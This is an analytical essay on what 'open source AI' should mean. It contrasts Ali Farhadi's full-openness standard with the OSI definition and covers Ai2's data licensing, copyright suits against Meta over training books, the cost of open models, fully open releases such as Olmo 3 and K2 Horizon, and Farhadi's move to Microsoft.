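The definition's defenders feared a standard that nobody could meet. Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, warned in the announcement from the Open Source Initiative (2024) that insisting on an "ideologically pristine" standard could backfire. The programmer Simon Willison was at first disappointed that the draft exempted training data, but came to see this as pragmatic. Willison (2024) pointed out in *Debate over “open source AI” term brings new push to formalize definition* that no model trained entirely on openly licensed data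 came near the best open-weight models. He mainly wanted to know from the label what he was allowed to do with a model.

This is a good argument against requiring openly licensed data, but Farhadi asks for data that people can get and inspect, which is easier to provide. Ai2 had already published Dolma, despite its uncertain legal status. So Farhadi's standard is not quite the purer one that Bdeir said no model builder would meet. A developer willing to take the legal risk could meet Farhadi's.

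Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Ai2, made the same distinction in *On the current definition of open-source AI*, an article about the August 2024 draft in his newsletter, Interconnects. He took open data to mean data that anyone could easily download and train on, and he acknowledged that only some of Dolma was legally clear. He called the draft "clearly a compromise around data" but found its central requirement reasonable, since a definition could not force developers to break the law. Lambert wrote the article partly to check Ai2's strategy against the draft, but the opinion in it is his own, and it is more favorable to the exemption than anything Farhadi is on record as saying.

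### When a closed model writes the training data

The scenario Farhadi raised at Disrupt is easy to imagine in post-training, where a developer needs many worked answers and can have another company's model write them. If the developer then publishes those answers along with everything else, is the result open source?

A model trained on answers generated by another company's model probably qualifies as open source under the OSAID. The definition has no special rule for generated data, but the developer would have to disclose where the answers came from, and anyone could train on the same answers to build an equivalent model. However, outsiders could not generate more of them once the other company had changed or withdrawn its model. The other company's terms might also apply to models trained on the answers, as Meta's naming rule does to models trained on Llama's output.

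Lambert discussed the related case of distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. He argued that even if Google released the pre-training data for its Gemma models, they should not count as open source unless Google also released the larger "teacher" model. But in that kind of training, the teacher may supply predictions that are not in the published text, whereas the answers in Farhadi's scenario are finished text before training begins.

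The question applies to the example answers in Ai2's own post-training sets. Where a closed model wrote an answer, Ai2 can publish the text but not the model. OLMo would probably still meet the OSAID. Whether it passes Farhadi's test depends on whether the closed model counts as part of the puzzle. One reason to think the text is enough is that nobody expects access to the people who wrote the web pages in a pre-training set. But if the answers shared a peculiar error, an outsider could trace it to the closed model and no further. Data Phoenix reports that Farhadi raised the question, but not how he would answer it.

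Another of Lambert's test cases was a closed base model fine-tuned on open data. He thought such a model should not be called open source and that the draft definition was right to rule it out. That rule excludes Ai2's Tülu 3 405B, which is based on Llama.

### What the label is worth in law

Lambert expected the definition to matter more to regulators than to customers, who would keep using Llama whatever it was called. The EU's AI Act puts a lighter burden on open-source models, and Maffulli told The Economist that Meta might be "abusing" the term to benefit from this. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who worked on the Act, said it contains conflicting definitions of open source. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI asked the sponsor of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, to work with the OSI on a precise definition of open source.

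The Act does not support Farhadi's standard. Open Future points out that the Act's definition of open source, like the OSI's, does not require developers to publish their training data or license it openly. A developer could therefore qualify for lighter treatment with a model that Farhadi would not call open source. Meta's licence is the likelier obstacle to Llama qualifying. The Act separately requires transparency about training data, and Open Future hoped regulators would use the OSAID's disclosure list as a reference when applying that requirement.

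The OSI planned to review the text every quarter but has not replaced version 1.0, which its website still listed on 1 December 2026 beside the OSI's *ATO 2026* (2026). Public discussion of a successor resumed only recently. In November, the OSI announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) that it had held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future.

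## Who has met his standard since, and what does it cost?

In 2023, Ai2 could release a model that met Farhadi's standard but failed the OSI's because of Ai2's licence, ImpACT. Farhadi told the Senate forum that the licence combined restrictions on use with a risk assessment that determined each user's rights.

Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* let anyone distribute a release, or something built from it, only if they wrote Ai2's restrictions into their own licence, binding the next user too. Ai2's *ImpACT License High Risk* allowed internal use but no distribution. Ai2 defined derivatives broadly, including any model trained on part of an Ai2 dataset and any application that embedded such a model.

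Ai2 released Dolma, its training corpus of 3 trillion tokens, under this licence in August 2023 and rated it medium risk. If a start-up had trained a tutoring model on a tenth of Dolma, using its own code, the app would still have come under Ai2's restrictions. The OSI insists on use for any purpose, so it would have to reject such terms even though anyone could download the data, just as it rejects Meta's acceptable-use policy. The high-risk terms also conflict with Farhadi's 2025 statement to the Associated Press that people who build on open-source software should be able to release the result for others to build on.

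Ai2 (2024) announced in its May newsletter that it had moved Dolma to ODC-By, a standard open-data licence, though Farhadi's own definition had not required the change. Users may now copy, change and redistribute the corpus for any purpose if they credit it. Ai2 extended the new terms to people who had already downloaded Dolma, and let anyone who had licensed a derivative under ImpACT choose a different licence. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a thread on the OSI's forum, one contributor concluded that OLMo now probably met the draft definition.

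### The legal risk of publishing data

ODC-By covers Ai2's rights in Dolma as a collection, but not the copyright in the web pages and books it contains, which belongs to other people.

Farhadi told the senators that American law discourages openness because it offers no safe harbour to developers who disclose how they built a model. Disclosure "can create the appearance of a violation", for example when people find their own writing in the data, though he thought there was usually no actual violation. In his view, training on copyrighted material was at least fair use (the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission), and courts should look for infringement only in what a model produces.

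By February 2025 Farhadi was less generous about other developers' motives. He guessed that some of the training data they withheld was questionable. He also told the Associated Press that data was "probably the most sacred part" of a model and that companies were right to value it, since preparing it is tedious and expensive.

*Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit over Llama, shows how disclosure can lead to a lawsuit. Three authors filed the *Complaint* (2023) on 7 July, relying on Meta's own paper about the original Llama. That paper listed 85 gigabytes of books, some of them from a dataset called Books3. Another paper, by EleutherAI, traced Books3 to Bibliotik, a "shadow library" that shares pirated books. The person who assembled Books3 had said publicly that it held 196,640 books. With this information already public, the three authors only had to look for their own titles in the dataset.

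Eleven days after authors sued Meta, the company released Llama 2 with a single vague sentence about its training data. The timing suggests the lawsuit may have led Meta to disclose less, though Meta had probably written most of the Llama 2 paper before the suit.

Outsiders are learning through the courts what went into Llama, but slowly, and not in a form that they could search for test questions. In January 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025) reported the authors' allegation that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had approved the use of LibGen, another shadow library. In September 2026, Meta named only nine magazine issues, from a span of 17 years, as training material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that a judge said this seemed "rather fanciful". PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge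 orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports that, the next month, a magistrate judge ordered Meta to identify everyone who decided to download LibGen or a similar library.

Meta has won the most important ruling so far, but narrowly. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that Meta's training on thirteen authors' books was fair use on the evidence before him. He added that such training would probably be illegal in most cases, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. The authors lost because they had offered no meaningful evidence of that harm.

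The case continues over how Meta got the books. Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users usually upload pieces of a file to others while downloading it. The authors say Meta infringed their copyright by uploading. In March 2026, Chhabria reluctantly let them add a claim that Meta also helped others infringe (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint*, 2026). In July he made them wait to appeal the fair-use ruling until a higher court could consider it alongside related cases (Law360, *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*).

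In October, Chhabria took over three newer suits by authors against Meta and linked a suit by publishers to *Kadrey*, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026). On 25 February 2027, he will hear motions that could decide claims without a trial. The first trial, in a related suit by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, is due on 3 May, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

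Even if Meta won completely on training, a fully open developer would still be exposed to copyright claims. Meta copied books to train on them, but a developer that publishes its corpus also gives copies to the public. In his Senate statement, Farhadi argued that filtering and processing leave a dataset that nobody would read in place of the originals. That may be true of fragments of web text, but it is harder to believe of whole books. Paying for the data might not help either, because a publisher that sells the right to train on a book is unlikely to let the buyer post it online. Meta considered spending up to $100 million on such training licences before giving up.

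Copyright doesn't explain everything Meta withholds, though. About two thirds of the data for the first two Llamas came from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Meta could publish its code for filtering such pages without republishing any of them. Competition, the reason Meta gave for Llama 2, better explains why it keeps that code private.

### Paying for open models

Ai2 accepted the legal risk, but it also had to pay for training. Its largest announced funding for open models is a five-year, $152 million initiative, backed by the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia, to build such models for science. That comes to about $30 million a year, while for-profit companies spend billions a year on computing power.

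When Farhadi's departure became public on 12 March 2026, Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, said the cost of competing at that scale had kept Farhadi from doing the work he wanted at Ai2. "The cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary," Hilf told the Seattle technology site GeekWire. He said the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of philanthropic money. He added that Ai2 would continue to develop OLMo and had full funding for its 2026 programmes.

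Ai2's funding after that is less certain. It now depends mainly on the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Paul Allen left instructions to create. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its general annual support for Ai2 with grants for specific proposals and would probably favor practical applications of AI over open foundation models. A fund spokesperson said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its broader strategy.

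Most of the cost Hilf described is the cost of training a very large model, whether or not it is open. Once a company has paid for that, publishing the rest is cheap. The training data for the largest fully open release of 2026 takes up 21.6 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive. A company that already gives away its weights has also given up much of the income it could earn by selling access to them. Publishing Llama's data would still expose Meta to legal risk and help its competitors, but Meta could not cite a lack of money as Ai2 can.

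### How good are fully open models?

In 2024, Meta complained that no model meeting the OSI's definition was state of the art. Fully open models have improved a great deal since then, although the best open-weight models have improved too.

Olmo 3 came close to its open-weight rivals at modest sizes. Its 7-billion-weight chat model matched or beat Llama 3.1, which was 16 months older, as well as Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba and Gemma 3 from Google. The 32-billion-weight reasoning model still trailed Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, but Ai2 had trained it on about a sixth as many tokens. Ai2 then ran its reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 113,000 GPU hours. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* blog post, the resulting Olmo 3.1 gained these amounts over the November version:

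| Test | What it measures | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Following unfamiliar instructions | More than 20 |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | More than 5 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | More than 4 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | More than 4 |

The ZebraLogic gain deserves some caution, since Spiesberger and colleagues found copies of many of its puzzles in Olmo 3's post-training data.

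The lead among fully open models has since moved to Abu Dhabi, where the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released K2-V2 in December 2025. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the model outperformed Alibaba's 72-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 and came close to the performance of the 235-billion-weight Qwen 3.

On 3 September 2026, IFM released six more models, called K2 Horizon. The smallest, with 0.9 billion weights, is for devices such as smartwatches. The largest has 375 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the largest Olmo 3, and uses 23 billion of them for each token. IFM's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters he wanted to show "what a truly open model release can look like" (*Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026).

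IFM described its three smallest models as a new state of the art for their sizes, and all six as "top-tier". IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B* reports that the second-largest model scored better on reasoning and agentic tasks (those in which a model takes a series of actions) than open-weight models up to 15 times its size. IFM did not claim first place for its largest model. IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* compares that model with rivals using scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis where they exist, and IFM's own tests elsewhere.

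Meta's complaint no longer holds for small models. Among the largest models, the open-weight ones closest to the best American models in August 2026 came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, and neither publishes its training data.

K2 Horizon may not fully meet Farhadi's standard, despite what the headlines suggested. Reuters reported that the release included the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. But at launch, the page for the 36-billion-weight model had only the final checkpoint, with the rest promised for later. By November, *K2-Horizon* (2026) listed the data, 380 checkpoints, 17 code repositories and logs from 58 training runs.

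Some of the data is still missing. IFM promised "training data or detailed data-construction recipes", and gives only the recipe where it cannot redistribute the text. The OSI's definition allows for this, but Farhadi's standard of "every part of the puzzle" does not. Read literally, his test would exclude the largest model released in his spirit. A sensible version would probably allow the gap, since IFM withholds only what it says it cannot share, and outsiders can resume its training runs from any of hundreds of points.

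### DeepSeek and OpenAI

Farhadi did not always apply his distinction strictly. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry with a powerful model that was cheap to train. It published the weights and described its methods, but withheld the training data. Farhadi called its success "a proof point that open source will win" on a GeekWire podcast that February. The same month, he told the Associated Press that open-weight models are not open source.

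He could defend both remarks. On the podcast he was describing how quickly researchers progress when they build on each other's work, and DeepSeek's published methods were a good example. Its approach shared elements with Ai2's Tülu 3, and Ai2 was learning from DeepSeek in return. But if DeepSeek's success is a victory for open source, a developer can deliver much of what Farhadi valued without publishing its data, and Meta could make that argument for Llama.

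Ai2 was more careful in August 2025, when OpenAI released its own open-weight models. Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led the OLMo project, welcomed the release, putting "open source" in quotation marks. She told GeekWire that progress also needs open data, transparent training methods, intermediate checkpoints and shared evaluations. OpenAI had described its models' architecture in some detail, but said of the training data only that it focused on science, technology, coding and general knowledge. It had called the models "open-weight", so Hajishirzi had no false label to correct and was instead asking the company to release more.

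### From Llama to Muse

Meta turned from Llama to a closed model, Muse Spark, in late 2025, according to Eadicicco and Gold in *Meta just picked a side in a big debate*. On 10 August 2026 it partly returned to open weights by releasing Muse Glimmer, a group of smaller models that can run on a laptop. It said it would also publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model.

Meta released Glimmer under an open-source licence, which Llama lacked, but it released only the weights, so Glimmer fails Farhadi's test for the same reason Llama did.

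Meta trained Glimmer by distillation, with the larger Muse Spark as the teacher. To reproduce Glimmer, an outsider would need the teacher as well as the training data and code. Nathan Lambert had described the same problem with Google's Gemma. If Meta used Spark 1.2 as the teacher, publishing that version's weights might provide the missing model.

Meta has changed its licence more than its vocabulary. In an essay published with Glimmer, Zuckerberg wrote that "American open source models" should be the best in the world, and he also used "open source" for foreign models released only as weights. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*, called Glimmer both open source and open-weight. Zuckerberg also argued in the essay that American developers are at a disadvantage in obtaining training data and that policy should reduce the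 barriers. Farhadi had asked the Senate forum for legal protection too, but as an incentive for developers to be open about their data.

### Farhadi at Microsoft

Less than two weeks after Ai2 announced his departure, Farhadi said he was joining Microsoft. Hajishirzi went too, along with Ranjay Krishna, who had led Ai2's Molmo models, and Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's chief operating officer. By August, Farhadi led Microsoft's Superintelligence team, which builds the company's own frontier models.

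Microsoft has not open-sourced those models. Farhadi told GeekWire that month that he was still "a big advocate of open source", but that the industry had changed since his time at Ai2, with more credible Western open-source models and businesses forming around them. He did not rule out an open-source or open-weight release from Microsoft, though GeekWire saw no sign of one in the near term.

Much of his new work depends on keeping data private. His team is building a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic from its clinical records, and Microsoft promises such customers that their data and working methods will not leak into shared models. "We all thought that IP is your data," he said. "But we learned that IP is also how you work." A year and a half earlier, he had said that one reason other companies would not publish their data was its value as intellectual property.

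According to Hilf, Farhadi wanted to do research at the frontier of large-scale AI, which Ai2 could not afford. The companies that can afford it mostly keep their best models closed. One reading of his move to Microsoft is that researchers must choose between full openness and working at the largest scale, and that he chose scale. Farhadi publicly gave a different reason, writing that Microsoft offered the chance to build AI inside a "frontier ecosystem", by which he means combining models with a company's data, software and customers.

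The other reading is that his change of employer doesn't affect the argument. Outsiders can't search Llama's training data for test questions or resume its training from halfway, wherever Farhadi works. He never said that full openness was cheap, and he told the senators that the government should invest in the computing power and data it requires. IFM also released a far larger fully open model six months after he left Ai2, so the standard did not depend on him.

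The second reading is right about what "open source" should mean. The first casts more doubt on Farhadi's prediction, made on the DeepSeek podcast, that the United States would not move as fast in AI without communal, global efforts, however much money it invested. He now works for a company that is relying heavily on such investment.
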